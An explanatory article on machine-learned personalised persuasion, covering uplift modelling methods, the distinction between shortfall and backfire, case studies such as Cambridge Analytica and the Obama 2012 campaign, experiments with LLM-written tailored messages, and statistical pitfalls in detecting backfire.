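# Machine-Learned Personalised Persuasion: When It Works, When It Backfires, and When It Manipulates

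## What is machine-learned personalised persuasion, and what counts as backfire?

Personalised persuasion means tailoring a persuasive message, or choosing who receives it, based on what the sender knows or predicts about a person. Shopkeepers and canvassers have always done some of this using their own judgment. In the machine-learned version, a statistical model fitted to records of many people's past behaviour makes the predictions, chooses the message or its recipients, or writes the message. Advertisers and political campaigns are the best-known users, and the political form is often called microtargeting.

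Targeting means choosing who receives a message, and tailoring means fitting the message to the recipient. A party that posts the same leaflet to 10,000 selected households is targeting without tailoring. A website that greets every visitor with text suited to their browsing history tailors its message but doesn't choose who receives it. A fair test compares a tailored message with a generic one written for everybody, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the tailoring made it persuasive or it was simply a good message.

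### Three jobs for a model

One use of machine learning is to predict who will respond. If a charity has 100,000 names on file and money for 10,000 letters, a model can rank the names so that the charity writes to the top tenth. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes how American campaigns do this. Nickerson directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign, and Rogers co-founded an institute that tests progressive groups' communications. Campaigns compute a behaviour score, which estimates how likely a person is to vote or donate, a support score, which estimates how likely the person is to prefer the campaign's candidate, and a responsiveness score, which predicts how the person will react if the campaign gets in touch.

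Only responsiveness is directly about persuasion, and it is easy to confuse with support. A support score of 50 out of 100 means that about half of the voters with similar records prefer the candidate, but any one of them may hold strong views rather than be undecided. To predict responsiveness, a campaign needs an experiment that measures how contact changed people's answers or actions, and then a model of who changed most (an uplift model). Campaigns also use responsiveness scores to avoid contacting people they expect to react badly.

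Machine learning can also choose among ready-made messages. A gym might have one advertisement about getting fit, one about meeting people and one about the price. Software on a social media platform predicts which advertisement each user is most likely to click and shows them that one.

The newest use of machine learning in personalised persuasion is to write the message or adapt it during a conversation. For example, an energy company's chatbot might urge a householder to install a heat pump. If the householder worries about noise, the chatbot's next reply addresses noise, and if the conversation moves to cost, the chatbot switches to arguments about cost.

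A single system can do all three jobs, but we can learn little about one job from evidence about another. For example, a campaign may be very good at finding receptive people but gain nothing by writing each of them a different letter.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

Suppose a health service wants to know whether a reminder letter gets people vaccinated against flu. It randomly chooses 10,000 of 20,000 adults to receive the letter. The other 10,000, the control group, get nothing. This random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, health, diligence and everything else, including traits nobody thought to record, so any later gap in vaccination rates too large to be chance must come from the letter. If clinics had instead written mainly to their regular patients, those patients might have been vaccinated anyway.

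Suppose 3,400 people in the letter group get vaccinated and 3,000 in the control group, or 34% against 30%. The average effect of the letter is the difference, 4 percentage points. An advertiser might prefer to say that the letter raised vaccination by 13%, since 34 is about 1.13 times 30. Both statements are true, but the relative figure sounds bigger, and it can sound enormous when very few people would have acted without the letter.

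Changes in opinion need a different unit because one study may use a seven-point scale and another a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the service also asks everybody to rate the vaccine's value from 0 to 100, and the average is 62 with the letter and 60 without it. Whether 2 points is a large difference depends on how much the answers vary, which is usually measured by the standard deviation (SD). When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. If the SD is 20, the effect is 2 divided by 20, or 0.1 SD. That would move somebody from the middle of the control group to a position above about 54% of it.

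An average effect can also hide differences between people. For example, half of the adults in each group might be under 40. If the letter raises vaccination from 20% to 28% among them and leaves it at 40% among older people, the overall effect is still 4 points. The conditional effects, meaning the average effects among people who share a characteristic, are 8 points and zero. Personalisation depends on such differences, because if everybody responded alike, a model would have nothing to learn about whom to contact or what to send them. The zero is also an average, so the letter may have encouraged some older people and put off others. No experiment shows the effect on a single person directly, since each person either got the letter or did not.

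Random assignment is also hard to get on advertising platforms. They offer "A/B tests", in which an advertiser runs two versions of an advertisement side by side. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024), a researcher's summary of work on these tools, explains that the platform's targeting algorithm shows the versions to different kinds of users, depending on what each version contains. If the gym's advertisement about meeting people wins, the test cannot show whether it was more persuasive or the algorithm showed it to more sociable people.

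### Backfire, shortfall and side cost

People use "backfire" to describe several different ways a message can disappoint. In a hypothetical experiment, a city council seeking support for a new tram line randomly assigns residents to receive no message, a generic leaflet, or a leaflet tailored to what the council infers from its data about each household.

| Group | Support the tram line | Trust the council |
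|---|---|---|
| No message | 50% | 60% |
| Generic leaflet | 56% | 60% |
| Tailored leaflet | 53% | 54% |

The tailored leaflet raised support by 3 percentage points compared with sending nothing, but it did 3 points worse than the generic leaflet. This is a shortfall, which means that a tailored message persuades less than a generic one, though it may still persuade people. The council wasted its effort on the tailoring, but the leaflet did not reduce average support.

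A message backfires when it moves people away from its aim, compared with receiving no message. If support in the tailored group had been 47%, the leaflet would have backfired by 3 points. The right-hand column shows a third kind of problem, a harmful side effect, which is damage to something other than the target opinion. Trust in the council is 6 points lower among people who got the tailored leaflet, perhaps because they wondered how the council knew so much about them.

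A tailored message can beat a generic one and still backfire. If the generic leaflet had cut support to 44% and the tailored one to 47%, tailoring would have helped, but both leaflets would have backfired. An experiment that compares two messages without a control group can therefore reveal a shortfall but not a backfire. Because effects differ between people, anyone claiming backfire also has to specify who was affected. The tailored leaflet's 3-point gain could be the average of an 8-point gain in one half of the city and a 2-point loss in the other.

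Psychologists have an older name for this, the boomerang effect. Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley are sometimes credited with inventing the term in their 1953 book *Communication and Persuasion*, but Cooper and Schneider had already written about "boomerang effects" in *Don't Be a Sucker* (1948), a study of how audiences responded to an anti-discrimination film. Zhao and Fink, in *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages*, define it more recently as a recipient's belief, attitude or behaviour moving in a direction contrary to the position the message advocates. This definition doesn't specify what the movement is measured against. Opinions drift during a campaign for many reasons, and somebody who likes the tram less in June than in May may have read about its cost in the newspaper. Comparing people with a control group, and not only with their own earlier answers, accounts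 for this drift.

### From direct mail to language models

Political personalisation by computer is about half a century old. In 1978 the American conservative fundraiser Richard Viguerie showed a reporter a locked room holding 3,000 rolls of magnetic tape, with the names and addresses of some 15 million likely donors to conservative causes. Moriyama (2022), in *Empire of Direct Mail*, describes how Viguerie's firm kept adding and deleting names, picked out the people likely to respond, and sent them letters made to seem personal. Later campaigns used voter files, the official registers that record whether each American voted, though not for whom. Until a 2002 law, states did not have to keep electronic records of who had voted in past elections, and campaigns made do with rough labels such as "2 of 4 voter" for someone who had voted in two of the last four general elections. By 2014 the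 big campaigns were scoring every voter in their databases, but Nickerson and Rogers thought many claims about the personal data campaigns buy were overblown. Data on magazine subscriptions and car purchases was expensive, covered few people and mostly added nothing to predictions of mass behaviour once a model included past behaviour. The most important thing campaigns bought was up-to-date phone numbers.

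Researchers found that the pages people "like" on Facebook correlate with their personality traits. A much-repeated result, cited in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, is that an algorithm given 300 likes can judge someone's personality more accurately than their spouse can. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested whether targeting people by personality also persuades them. In their largest experiment, they advertised a beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women on Facebook. They used likes to identify extraverted and introverted audiences, then showed each audience advertisements written for either its own type or the opposite type. The matched advertisements led to 238 purchases and the mismatched ones to 152, which Matz and colleagues report as 1.54 times the likelihood of buying.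 That is about 15 purchases per 100,000 people reached, compared with 10.

I would not read the 1.54 as the gain from tailoring, since a mismatched message may do worse than a generic one.

Only their third experiment, which advertised a puzzle game, included the company's standard advertisement. In that experiment, 0.37% of the people who saw the tailored version installed the game, compared with 0.32% of those who saw the standard one. None of the three experiments had a group that saw no advertisement, so none could have shown a backfire. All three also ran through Facebook's advertising system, where the A/B-test problem arises.

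By then a company had been selling the idea to politicians for years. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on American campaigns, became interested in the research on likes in late 2013 or early 2014 and hired Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, to apply it. (Michal Kosinski, one of Matz's co-authors, never worked for the company, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.) Commissioner Phillips describes the method in the US Federal Trade Commission's *Opinion of the Commission* (December 2019). Kogan's app paid people a few dollars to answer survey questions and share their Facebook data, falsely promising not to collect anything that identified them. Some 250,000 to 270,000 people agreed. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan trained a model on the participants' survey answers and likes,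 used it to give personality scores to friends who had not taken the survey, and matched the scores to voter records. The company was bankrupt and did not contest these facts.

The commercial claims went well beyond the evidence. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, searched the company's seized computers and reported to Parliament that it had found mostly standard methods and freely available software (ICO, 2020). The company's claim to hold over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults appeared exaggerated, and its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. Some of its own staff were sceptical. The ICO could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, and neither regulator measured whether the advertising changed any votes. The company's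 poor handling of personal data is much better documented than its power to persuade. The overselling was not limited to one firm. *Data campaigning* (Baldwin-Philippi, 2019) notes that journalists and campaign staff treated big data as integral to winning elections, while the scholarship was more mixed.

People still had to write the messages. Matz and colleagues could sort millions of users by personality, but somebody had to write one advertisement for introverts and another for extraverts, which kept the number of versions small. Language models, which generate text in response to instructions, remove that limit. A campaign can give a model one reader's profile and ask for a letter to that person, though experimenters have had to test whether such letters persuade better than generic ones. The personal information can also come from the conversation itself. Kogan needed an app to collect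 likes, whereas a person arguing with a chatbot may tell it why they disagree.

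## How does a model learn whom to persuade and whom to leave alone?

In the invented flu experiment, although older people were more likely to get vaccinated, the letter raised vaccination only among people under 40. A model that predicts who will get vaccinated would correctly give older people higher scores, but those scores would be a bad guide for choosing who gets the letter. Sending it to the people with the lowest scores would work well here, but only because younger people happened to be both less likely to get vaccinated and easier to persuade.

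Election campaigns used a similar shortcut, assuming that voters in the middle of the partisan scale were the most persuadable. MIT Technology Review's *How Obama Wrangled Data to Win His Second Term* (2012) describes a series of 2006 tests in which the women's group Emily's List mailed voters on behalf of Democratic candidates for governor. The mail barely moved people in the middle but had a far larger effect on people whose data marked them as soft Republicans. The shortcut fails partly because a middling score often reflects missing data. "The scores in the middle are the people we know less about," said Chris Wyant, who directed Obama's 2012 general election campaign in Ohio.

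What a sender needs to know is the conditional effect. In symbols, it is:

$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

X stands for what the sender knows about a person, and x for one description, such as "aged 34, no flu jab last year". Y(1) is what a person would do if sent the message, and Y(0) is what the same person would do if not sent it, where 1 means getting vaccinated and 0 means not. E means the average, and the vertical bar means "among people for whom". So τ(x) is the average difference the message makes to people who fit description x.

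Nobody ever observes both Y(1) and Y(0) for one person, so, as Wager and Athey (2017) explain in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, a model cannot train directly on the difference. Random assignment offers a way round this, because the model can compare similar people in the two groups:

$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y \mid T = 1, X = x\,] - E[\,Y \mid T = 0, X = x\,]$$

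T is 1 for people in the message group and 0 for people in the control group. Both terms are now averages of recorded behaviour. Ordinary campaign records rarely allow this subtraction because they lack random assignment.

### Two models and a subtraction

With two age groups, an analyst can do the subtraction on paper. With 30 characteristics, hardly any two people share the same description, and models have to fill the gaps. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, gave the most common method its name, the T-learner, with T for "two". It works like this:

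1. Take only the control group and train a model to predict the outcome from people's characteristics. Any standard prediction method will do.
2. Take only the people who got the message and train a separate model in the same way.
3. For each new person, run both models and subtract the control model's prediction from the message model's prediction.

For the 34-year-old who skipped last year's jab, the control model might predict a 22% chance of vaccination and the message model 29%, a predicted effect of 7 percentage points. The health service can estimate this effect for everyone in its records, including people who weren't in the experiment.

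The T-learner is simple and still in commercial use. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025), which describes a system for sales teams, compared four ways of estimating effects and chose the T-learner because its rankings of customers stayed stable from one run to the next. Researchers also used a T-learner when they reanalysed a climate advertising campaign to see whether it had backfired.

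The weakness of the two-model method is that neither model is fitted to estimate the difference. If the control model is 3 points too low for some kind of person and the message model is 3 points too high, the predicted effect is 6 points too high, which may be more than the message's average effect. The problem is worst when one group is small. Künzel and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary treatment that has exactly the same effect on everyone, tried on ten people and compared with a large control group. An analyst fits a straight line to the ten people and a more detailed curve, with jumps in it, to the many controls. Each choice is sensible, but after the subtraction the jumps appear in the estimated effect. Anyone who used that estimate to target people would treat the jumps as real differences between kinds of people.

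An alternative, the S-learner, trains a single model on everyone and includes the message as another input. The analyst then compares each person's predictions with and without the message. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) points out that such a model can end up not using the message variable at all. The S-learner therefore tends to miss real differences, whereas the T-learner is prone to spurious ones. Künzel and colleagues propose a compromise, the X-learner, which uses each group's model to fill in the other group's missing outcomes and then trains further models on the resulting differences. No method performed best in all of their simulations.

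With enough data, the choice of method matters less. Künzel and colleagues reanalysed an experiment from Michigan's 2006 primary election, in which 38,218 registered voters got a mailing that listed their own and their neighbours' voting records and promised an updated chart after the election. A control group of 191,243 got no mailing. The mailing raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average, and the three methods gave similar estimates of who had responded. The effect was largest among people who had voted in three of the previous five elections. Among those who had voted in only one, the mailing seemed to discourage a small number from voting. Some recipients were annoyed enough to call election officials and complain, but separate statistical tests are needed to tell whether this small negative group reflects a real effect or chance.

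### Causal forests

Wager and Athey's causal forest estimates how the effect itself differs between people. Each causal tree in the forest divides the people in an experiment by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are under 40 and then whether they had a jab last year. At each step, the algorithm picks the question that makes the estimated effects on either side differ the most, and it stops when the groups get too small. Within each final group, it subtracts the average outcome of the controls from the average outcome of the people who got the message. It grows thousands of trees on random subsamples and averages their estimates, because a single tree depends heavily on which people happened to be in the sample.

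An algorithm that searches for groups with different effects will find some that differ only by chance. To guard against this, Wager and Athey use one part of the data to choose the questions that define the groups and another part to estimate the effects, a method they call honesty. Coincidences in the first part may still produce a meaningless group, but they can't also inflate its estimated effect.

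Uplift models are hard to check, as they are to train, because no record shows how a message affected any one person. Analysts therefore set aside some of the experiment's participants, rank them by predicted effect, and divide the ranking into quarters or tenths. Within each group, they compare people who were sent the message with controls. If the model is useful, the difference in outcomes is larger in the top groups than in the bottom ones.

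### The people a message drives away

Uplift modellers sort people by what they would do with and without the message.

| Group | Industry nickname | If left alone | If contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | Persuadable | Doesn't act | Acts |
| Already convinced | Sure thing | Acts | Acts |
| Unreachable | Lost cause | Doesn't act | Doesn't act |
| Driven away | Sleeping dog | Acts | Doesn't act |

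Only the persuadable are worth contacting. *VALOR* (2026), a paper on selling cloud computing to businesses, explains that a salesperson may spend weeks on one customer, and that those weeks are wasted if the company would have bought anyway or will never buy. Contacting somebody in the driven-away group is worse, because it can lose a sale that would otherwise have happened.

No one can tell which label fits a particular person. Somebody who gets vaccinated after a letter may have been persuadable or already convinced. A model can instead estimate the conditional effect, which, for a message that asks for a yes-or-no action, is the percentage of people who are persuadable minus the percentage whom the message drives away. An effect of 6 points could mean that 6% are persuadable and none are driven away, or that 10% are persuadable and 4% are driven away.

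Good evidence that the driven-away group exists comes from companies trying to keep their customers. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) studied an experiment on about 65,000 customers of a mobile phone company, which encouraged a random selection of them to switch to plans that would have saved them money. Over the next three months, 10% of those who got the advice left, compared with 6% of the control group. According to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*, the advice alerted some customers to how much they were spending, and seeing a new plan encouraged others to look at what competitors offered. Customers whose usage was erratic or falling and who often ran over their allowance were the most likely to leave, while those with steady or rising usage were much less likely to.

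Companies usually aim such offers at the customers most likely to leave. Stochastic Solutions, a firm that sells uplift modelling as an alternative, argues that this is risky because these customers tend to be dissatisfied and often stay only out of lethargy, so a phone call from the company can prompt them to leave. The firm has a commercial interest in this argument, but Ascarza's later work supports it.

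That work is Ascarza (2018), *Retention Futility*, which uses two more field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza used a type of random forest to predict how much each customer would respond, then used the experimental results to estimate what would have happened under different ways of choosing whom to contact. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* reports that choosing customers by predicted response cut departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than choosing them by their risk of leaving. In some cases, contacting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

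*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reports a similar result from a subscription shopping service that used to send retention messages to every customer whose predicted chance of staying fell below a cut-off. After a randomised experiment, a causal forest picked out only 6.47% of customers as worth contacting, far fewer than before. The customers with the lowest predicted chance of staying had reacted badly to the messages. The paper suggests that they may have found the messages intrusive, but this is a guess because the experiment measured only what customers did.

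### How accurate does targeting have to be?

Suppose a message wins over 6 in every 100 people in a group of 6,000 and loses 4 in every 100 in a group of 4,000. Sending it to all 10,000 gains 360 supporters and loses 160, a net gain of 200. A sender who could tell the two groups apart perfectly would write only to the 6,000 and gain 360 supporters without losing any.

Suppose the sender has a model that correctly classifies 70% of the people in each group. The sender writes to 4,200 people who respond well, gaining 252 supporters, and mistakenly to 1,200 who respond badly, losing 48. The net gain is 204 supporters, only 4 more than from writing to everyone. With 60% accuracy, the net gain is 152, which is fewer than from writing to everyone.

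| Who gets the message | Messages sent | Gained | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 10,000 | 360 | 160 | 200 |
| Perfect targeting | 6,000 | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| Model with 70% accuracy | 5,400 | 252 | 48 | 204 |
| Model with 60% accuracy | 5,200 | 216 | 64 | 152 |

The model breaks even at an accuracy of 360/(360 + 160), or about 69%. More generally, if G is what the message gains among the people it helps and L is what it loses among the people it harms, the model needs an accuracy above G/(G + L) to beat sending to everybody. If the message lost only 1 point among the 4,000, or 40 supporters, the model would need more than 90% accuracy, and if the message harmed nobody, no model could beat sending it to everybody. The model has to be more accurate when the backfire is milder, because wrongly skipping a persuadable person then loses more support than sparing somebody else saves.

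That holds when messages are free. If each one is expensive, even the 60% model is useful, because it nets 152 supporters from 5,200 messages, while messaging 5,200 people chosen at random would net 104. An email campaign and a team of door-to-door canvassers could reasonably make opposite decisions about using the same model.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. A model that selects 90% of the people who respond well but leaves out only 40% of those who respond badly sorts 7,000 of the 10,000 correctly, the same as the evenly balanced model, yet it wins over a net 228 people, 24 more. The useful test of a targeting model is therefore how many people it wins over in total, compared with sending to everybody or, if the budget is fixed, to the same number of people chosen at random.

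### An experiment with student aid reminders

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, made that comparison for more than 53,000 community college students at the City University of New York. American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year, and the university wanted more of them to file by a priority deadline in June. Students in the control group got the usual emails from their college. The others also got a series of texts and emails saying that they had not yet renewed, where to find help, and that they might pay more for college if they didn't file. In 2017 a random half of 25,167 students got these reminders, which raised filing by the deadline from 37% to 43%, an average effect of 6.4 points. In 2018 the average effect was 12.1 points.

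Athey and colleagues then used the 2017 results to estimate what would have happened if the university could have reminded only half of the students. Because the reminders had been assigned at random, they could take the half that any given rule would have picked and compare the students in it who were reminded with those who weren't. They always scored students with models trained on other students.

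| Which half gets reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everybody |
|---|---|
| A random half | 50% |
| Students least likely to file unaided | Less than a third |
| Largest predicted effect, causal forest | About 68% |
| Largest predicted effect, combined model | About 75% |

Starting with the students least likely to file, as a college worried about students missing out would naturally do, worked clearly worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues think this is because a text message is a weak push, which gets students to file if they are already close to doing so. Their data showed, for instance, that the reminders did less for students who had dropped out during the year. For large groups, starting with the students *most* likely to file did better than the causal forest.

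The combined model first uses the control group to predict each student's chance of filing unaided. It then assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing (the chance of filing divided by the chance of not filing) by the same factor. If the factor were 1.3, a 5% chance of filing would rise to 6.4%, a 50% chance to 56.5%, and a 95% chance to 96.1%. The model therefore favours students with a middling chance of filing unaided. The assumption is crude, but it leaves only one number about the reminder to estimate from the experiment, whereas the causal forest has to estimate a separate effect for every kind of student from data in which those effects are faint. Adding the forest's estimates to the combined model did not improve it and may have made it slightly worse. The 95% confidence intervals for the forest (60% to 77%) and the combined model (67% to 84%) overlap, so their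 ranking is less certain than the failure of the rule that favoured unlikely filers.

Athey and colleagues found no sign that the reminders discouraged anyone from filing. By the arithmetic above, reminding everyone was therefore the best policy, unless the reminders cost money or took up attention the college needed for something else.

Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) argue in *The Amenability Framework* that predicting behaviour can sometimes rank people better than estimating the effect directly. An advertising campaign may change the behaviour of only 200 or 300 people in every 100,000, so noise makes it very hard to learn how the effect varies from person to person. Interest in a product is much easier to predict. If people with more interest are always easier to sway, ranking them by interest puts them in the right order without any estimate of the effect. They report advertising data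 in which such predictions did better than direct estimates. The argument is plausible for products that hardly anybody buys, because even the most interested people are far from certain to buy, and advertising could still make them more likely to.

Targeting people by a predicted outcome requires knowing how that prediction relates to their response. Among the students, those most likely to file responded better than those least likely to, and among phone customers, those at the highest risk of leaving were sometimes the wrong ones to contact. In a programme for monitoring blood pressure at home, by contrast, patients in greater need seemed to benefit more. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) compares 7,278 participants with similar patients outside the programme. After six months, 74.2% of participants had their blood pressure under control, against 69.0% of the others. Among patients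 who started with uncontrolled blood pressure, the figures were 62.6% and 50.4%, a gap more than twice as wide. The patients were matched on their records rather than randomly assigned, so part of the gap may reflect differences that the records missed. In unemployment insurance, the prediction may be unrelated to the response. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites a study in which the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the programme's services changed the outcome.

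*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* also notes that an organisation may have good reasons to put need first anyway, such as a shared sense of who deserves help. A college could decide, for the sake of fairness, to remind the students least likely to file, knowing that fewer of them will respond. But it shouldn't expect that choice to produce the most applications.

### The Obama campaign's persuasion scores

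The best-documented political use of these methods is Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign. David Nickerson, who directed the campaign's experiments, describes the one behind its persuasion model in *Persuasion and Persistence* (2025). The campaign started with about 750,000 registered voters in 19 competitive states, all with working landlines. Analysts paired similar voters, matching them on up to 13 traits such as age, party registration and support score, and randomly assigned one of each pair to get a call. In January and February 2012, volunteers dialled 345,481 numbers and completed 54,649 calls. They asked whom the voter supported and, unless the voter was already certain, talked about the economy and the middle class.

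A few days later, a polling firm that knew nothing of the experiment surveyed both halves of the pairs. Among people who named a candidate, 48.1% of the call group chose Obama, compared with 46.0% of the controls. Only 38% of the call group had spoken to a volunteer, so Nickerson estimates that a completed call raised Obama's share by about 5 points. An automated survey 6 to 10 weeks after the calls also estimated a 5-point effect, but had so few respondents that the true effect could easily have been zero. Another survey in June found no effect.

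The campaign then looked for the traits of the people whose views had shifted and built a persuasion score from 0 to 10, which it used to direct its television and digital advertising and its volunteers. It is hard to tell how good the score was. The margin of error on the 5-point average runs from about 1 point to 9, and for a group a tenth of the size it would be roughly 13 points either way, so the experiment showed little about how types of voters differed. Nickerson says the analysts validated the score in several ways. The one he describes was to check that people with higher scores more often told pollsters they were undecided, but being undecided does not mean a phone call can persuade someone. A stronger test would have been a second experiment, with random calls to people with high and low scores.

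Timing was also a problem. The Obama campaign's model learned from voters whose views shifted in February, but the shift had disappeared by June. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2017) warn campaigns not to trust early data suggesting that they can persuade large numbers of people.

The campaign also tested which messages suited which voters by posting different leaflets to randomly chosen voters and polling them afterwards. Some of the results surprised it. Older women thought better of Obama's health policies after reading about free preventive check-ups, while younger women responded to messages about contraceptive coverage and a ban on charging women more for insurance. His arguments about Medicare, the health programme for people over 65, moved voters aged 45 to 65 more than those already enrolled. MIT Technology Review reports that messages on equal pay and women's health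 worked best on voters with support scores of only 20 to 40, so the campaign mailed them to women it would once have ignored as Mitt Romney supporters.

Obama won, and much of the press gave his data team part of the credit, but he had led in the polls for almost the whole race. When The Intercept (2015) asked Nickerson whether anyone could put a number on what big data had added, he said "the answer is 'no.'"

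## How can backfire be measured without mistaking noise for harm?

To detect backfire, a study needs a comparison group that gets no message. It also needs a group that gets a generic message, to detect whether the tailored message is less effective than a generic one. A third group should get a message tailored to a different kind of person. A tailored message may persuade people simply because it is well written, and this third group shows whether its fit to the reader matters.

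*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) included all four groups. GPT-4 wrote short messages on political issues, some based on the reader's real politics and demographics, some on false ones and some on none. Results on two of the issues show why each group is useful.

| Gain over no message, in percentage points | NATO | Digital privacy |
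|---|---|---|
| Tailored message | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Mismatched message | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Generic message | 8.4 | 6.4 |

On NATO, the generic message was more persuasive than both the tailored and the mismatched one. An experiment without the generic message would have made tailoring look highly effective, because the tailored message was almost six times as persuasive as the mismatched one. The mismatched message did 7 points worse than the generic one. Without a control group, that gap might have been mistaken for backfire, but the comparison with the control group showed that the mismatched message had not pushed people away on average. On digital privacy, messages written for the wrong person worked as well as messages written for the right one, so the fit contributed nothing. The tailored message's small lead over the generic one on that issue could easily be chance.

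### How many people did the message drive away?

No experiment can show which individuals a message drove away, because it can't pair outcomes in one group with outcomes in the other (*Path-specific harm decomposition*, 2026). With a yes-or-no outcome, though, the two groups' averages set a maximum on how many people the message could have driven away.

Let p₀ be the share of people who say yes without the message. Uplift modellers divide these people into the already convinced, who would also say yes with the message, and the driven away, who would say no with it. If C and D are the two groups' shares of everyone in the experiment, then p₀ = C + D, so D = p₀ − C. The experiment measures p₀ but not C, so it cannot determine D exactly.

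D is largest when C is smallest. C can't be less than zero, so D can't be more than p₀. Everybody in D says no after the message, so D also can't be more than 1 − p₁. At the other end, C can't be more than p₁, because the already convinced say yes after the message too. D is therefore at least p₀ − p₁, or zero if that is negative:

$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; D \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1)$$

Suppose 33% of people say yes without a message and 40% with it. That 7-point gain is as large as the one among Republicans in the climate campaign that Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021) reanalysed in *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*. The formula gives a range from 0% to 33%. Both ends fit the data exactly:

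| Group | Nobody driven away | As many as possible driven away |
|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | 7% | 40% |
| Already convinced | 33% | 0% |
| Unreachable | 60% | 27% |
| Driven away | 0% | 33% |

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls D the "fraction negatively affected". Others call it the treatment harm rate, and *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits the basic bounds to work by Gadbury and colleagues in 2004. Even a million more participants would not narrow the range, as they would a margin of error. Kallus gives the example of a website test in which each version of a page gets clicks from half of the users who see it. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking.

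However, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* that a population can reach the upper end only in extreme cases. In the 33% and 40% example, everyone who would say yes without the message would have to say no with it. Under the mild assumption that these people are at least as likely as everyone else to say yes with the message, D can be at most p₀(1 − p₁), or about 20%. That is still a lot of people, but it is only an upper limit. Reporting that the message "may have backfired on a third of its audience" would be true but would tell the reader almost nothing.

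Knowing more about the participants can raise the lower limit on the share of people harmed. Suppose the audience consists of two equal groups. The message raises the share saying yes from 30% to 50% in the first group and lowers it from 36% to 30% in the second. The overall figures are still 33% and 40%, but the message must have turned at least 6% of the second group, or 3% of everybody, from yes to no. Kallus found a similar pattern in French data on job counselling for unemployed people. Replacing private counselling with public counselling would have slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. The averages alone were consistent with no harm to anybody. Once Kallus took people's characteristics into account, the lower limit rose above zero, so the change would have kept some people from finding work in that time.

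When a message's average effect is positive, proof that it drove some people away has to come from a subgroup whose average effect is negative. But subgroup averages are noisier than the overall average, and several common problems can make one negative even when the message did no harm.

### Asking the same people twice

People's answers vary even when they see no message, so asking each person's opinion before and after a message and counting those who moved the wrong way would include some of this ordinary variation as backfire. Somebody who usually feels lukewarm about a tram line may rate it 9 out of 10 after an easy journey and 6 a month later. People who give an unusually high or low answer the first time tend to give a less extreme one the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

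How far answers drift back depends on the question's test–retest reliability, which is the correlation between people's answers on two occasions when nothing has happened in between. If the answers are equally spread out both times, the expected second answer is:

$$\text{second answer} = \text{average} + r \times (\text{first answer} - \text{average})$$

Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, use simulated data with reliabilities (r) of 0.40 and 0.85 to show how regression to the mean can look like a backfire. If people believe a false claim at 5 out of 10 on average, and a correction lowers everyone's belief by 1 point, those who first answered 1 would drift up to 3.4 on the less reliable question, and the correction would bring them down to 2.4. They would seem to believe the claim 1.4 points more than before, although the correction worked for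 all of them. On the more reliable question they would end at 0.6, a fall of 0.4 points.

The same review describes a vaccine experiment in which Horne and colleagues measured the attitudes of 315 adults before and after, with a control group. Participants who started with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines became more favourable, and those who started with the most favourable became less so. Horne and colleagues attributed the second change to regression to the mean.

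*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a control group matters. Participants rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10. One claim was that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly made of meat. Some participants then read a correction of each claim, and everybody rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, on a typical claim, 24% of the people who had read no correction raised their belief by at least 2 points, compared with 13% of those who had read one. Without the control group, that 13% could have been mistaken for backfire. Repetition probably caused some of the rise in the uncorrected group, since claims tend to seem truer when people have met them before. The first experiment did not assign people to the groups at random, but the second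 did and produced the same pattern.

### Unreliable questions

People rated some of the 21 claims less consistently than others, and these less reliable claims showed more apparent backfire. The correlation between reliability and backfire was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Claims that participants considered important did not backfire more, although they should have if people resist corrections that threaten something they care about. A claim can be unreliable because the question is poor or because people have no settled opinion on it, as is probably the case with the ingredients of Marmite.

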